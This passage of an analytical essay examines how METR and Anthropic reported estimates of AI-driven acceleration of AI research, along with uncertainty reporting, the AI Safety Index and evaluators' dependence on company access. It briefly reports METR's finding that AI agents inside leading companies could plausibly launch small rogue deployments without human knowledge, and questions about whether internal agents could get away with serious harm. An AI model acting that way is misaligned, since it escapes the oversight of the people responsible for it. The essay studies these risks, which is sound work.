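speed-up from AI = 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

METR's "about twice" therefore implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, which fits Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes about 1.2 to 2.1. These results are probably too low, because AI was already helping a little during METR's baseline period. If AI made research 20% faster in that period, the speed-up compared with no AI would be 1.2 × 1.67, or about 2. The 80% share is a subjective estimate, and METR considered it very uncertain.

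#### Different dates

Anthropic described its models as of mid-July, and METR described October. The benchmark scores look more like a sudden change in October 2025, followed by steady growth at the faster rate, than a gradual increase in pace. If so, the pace was already close to 2 in mid-July, and the different dates explain almost none of the disagreement. If the pace had instead risen steadily from 1 in October 2025 to 2 a year later, it would have been about 1.75 in mid-July, and the different dates would explain a quarter of a point.

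Adding newer models that Anthropic had not yet released raised the benchmark figure from 1.7 to 1.9. The difference was due partly to when each calculation was made and partly to who had access to the models, since nobody outside the company could have included them without its permission.

#### What remained in dispute

The two public statements concern different quantities and dates, which explains most of the contradiction between them. It does not explain why Anthropic's public and private reports differ, since both covered the same models on the same date. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of 2 overall. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

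KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR has the better case, because "not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2, and readers would plan differently for each. METR and Anthropic disagreed less about the pace than about how to describe an estimate so close to a threshold, much as tiny differences between the asteroid centres' estimates once led to different Torino ratings.

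Under a rule based on "cannot rule out", Anthropic's private statement that it had plausibly passed a factor of 2 would have been enough to trigger the threshold in August. A rule based on the best estimate would not have triggered it. The choice of rule changes the date for the extra security, even though the estimate of the pace stays the same.

By the time Rodriguez finished her account, Anthropic had said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold. It based this conclusion on its current pace and what it expected from its next models, and it was still evaluating the implications.

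### How sure could METR be?

METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the benchmark figure of 1.9. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Like the spread of a single-model weather ensemble, the interval leaves out any error in the statistical model itself. A reader shown only "1.5 to 2.8" would think a pace of 1.2 was nearly impossible.

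Ord's objection concerns another modeling choice, whether to allow for a one-off jump in ability. Anthropic's Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs tend to produce a jump of this kind. If the analysis allows for one, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. The later unreleased models continued the faster trend, which is some evidence against Ord's explanation, and METR thought they made a lasting change more plausible. But a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

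Outsiders can test parts of METR's case against public data. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did this expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. However, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that benchmark scores were the main evidence Anthropic had allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Critics therefore couldn't examine the evidence that persuaded METR most.

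Everyone involved also measured tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress on messier work may have been slower than the scores suggest. It may also have been faster, since AI's progress on mathematics benchmarks had not sped up much while it was solving famous open problems.

#### Why staff reported much larger numbers

Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated the polls, which people answered with emoji, as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it would be consistent with the company's pace doubling, because it describes how fast individual employees work rather than how fast the company progresses.

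METR (2026) had shown in July how quickly such numbers shrink. Suppose that AI increases code output by a factor of M, and that researchers used to spend a share β of their time writing code. A standard economic formula then puts the gain in a researcher's overall output at:

gain = M^β

If code output rises eightfold and coding took half of the researcher's time, the gain is √8, or about 2.8. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. METR also suggested that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function. If half of the eightfold output is padding, the real increase is fourfold and the gain is 2.

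Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if people worked four times as fast, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast. Its tentative estimate at the time was that people were actually working about 1.55 times as fast. One company can thus honestly produce the numbers 12, 8, 2.8 and 2 for different quantities that a headline would call "the AI speed-up".

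#### Disagreement within the team

METR reported that its staff still had considerable uncertainty and disagreement after seeing the evidence, though most of those who worked on the project had come to believe that the pace had roughly doubled. Few organisations disclose this much. Still, "most" could mean six people in ten or nine in ten, and it doesn't show whether the others favoured a higher or lower figure. The range of 1.3 to 3 doesn't answer either question, because it describes what would not have surprised the team, and it could be wide even if everyone agreed on it.

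Ajeya Cotra of METR chose to make her own opinion public. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she thought that the threshold "has already been crossed", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had called this plausible in its formal review, but that review covered July's models and she was writing in November.

### Does the AI Safety Index show the spread behind its grades?

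Some outsiders grade developers without special access. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades for their safety practices. In the July 2025 edition, the institute averaged the experts' grades in each of six areas, then averaged the six area grades. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+.

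That edition did not show how far the experts disagreed. The institute kept each expert's grades confidential so that the experts could be candid. An average of C could come from six experts who all gave a C, or from three who gave an A and three who gave an F.

It is reasonable to protect panel members' candour, especially if they may later want to work with a company. But the institute could still show the spread by publishing the highest and lowest grade in each area, which would not reveal who gave them. The second average can also hide differences between areas, since a company could earn its C by doing well at publishing information and badly at preparing for catastrophe, although here readers can see this in the separate grades for each area.

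### Proposals for reporting uncertainty

Verdicts about AI risk still often come without numbers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside four leading companies "plausibly" could start small rogue deployments, which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. The report gave no probability for readers to compare with another estimate.

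*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of Anthropic, recommends publishing a standard error with each test score. If a model answers 80 of 100 unrelated questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap between that score and a 75% threshold. Miller also recommends a larger standard error when questions come in related groups, because a model that misunderstands one passage may get every question about it wrong. These error bars reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. They don't show whether the test measures the dangerous capability, which was the larger problem with both Anthropic's survey and the benchmark index.

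METR's separate verdicts on reasoning, information and agreement address that larger problem, and METR has already used them on a real report. They also let an evaluator say that a conclusion is right but badly supported without seeming to contradict itself. However, the label "significant issues" covers a wide range. METR defined a significant issue as one that adds meaningful uncertainty without affecting the key conclusion, so readers learn that they should be less confident, but not how much less.

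In October 2026, METR proposed a standard set of questions for assessing whether developers might lose control of their AI systems:

- whether a developer's own incidents show that its models are misaligned, and whether training may be hiding worse evidence
- whether the AI agents a company uses internally could get away with serious harm
- how much automation is speeding up the company's progress.

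Fixing the questions in advance would prevent some false disagreements, like the one between "faster than without AI" and "faster than last year". It would also make it harder for a developer to choose the most reassuring measure of its pace. For the same reason, METR had recommended in May that Anthropic track measures such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research, which can show a change in pace before a staff survey does.

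Anthropic's risk reports also consider separately the risk from the company's own models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approves of reporting both the absolute risk and the risk that one company adds, given that its competitors exist. Suppose that five companies each have a model that could help to cause the same disaster, and that any one of the models would be enough. Withdrawing one model might barely reduce the risk, so each company could call its own contribution "very low" while the total risk was high.

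METR has also developed a way to report on evidence it cannot publish. Its November assessment opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the withheld evidence, but they know that it exists and that the conclusions depend on it. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

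### Evaluators who need permission

METR takes no payment for these assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and credits for using them. It does not seem short of money, since METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026. But METR depends on companies for access, because an evaluator that a company stops inviting can no longer examine the models and internal data that matter most.

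The terms have improved over time.

| METR's work | What the developer could do before publication |
|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February report (May 2026) | Redact sensitive information, or veto the whole review |
| *Frontier Risk Report* (data from February and March 2026) | Withhold or redact its own information, or leave the project without anyone being told, but not veto the report |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed (November 2026) | Redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so |

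Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted the May review, but its power to do so could still have influenced what METR wrote, and outsiders could not easily tell. Companies could also withdraw from the *Frontier Risk Report* without readers knowing. If a fifth company had joined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, seen alarming results and withdrawn, the published report would look the same. Companies with something to hide have the most reason to leave, so the ones that remain may give too reassuring a picture of the industry.

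METR was unusually open about how it held back in that project. To keep good working relationships with the companies, it contested redactions only when they seemed important. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is more of a problem because a government deciding which company to inspect first would want them. METR said it stood by its conclusions despite these pressures.

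Some of developers' reasons for secrecy are good. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions in November made METR's work harder to check. According to KSL, he said that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other companies a road map for going faster. If faster progress is the danger, publishing that explanation would increase it. But secrecy also protects the company's business, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind any particular redaction.

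An evaluator can avoid these conditions by testing models after their release. METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Nobody could veto those reports. But evaluators can't test unreleased models this way, and including such models raised the estimate of Anthropic's benchmark growth from 1.7 to 1.9.

Other people could demand the evidence. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors, has the authority to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz criticises it for not requesting one for the August report. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the roughly 100-page report METR wrote before the redactions.
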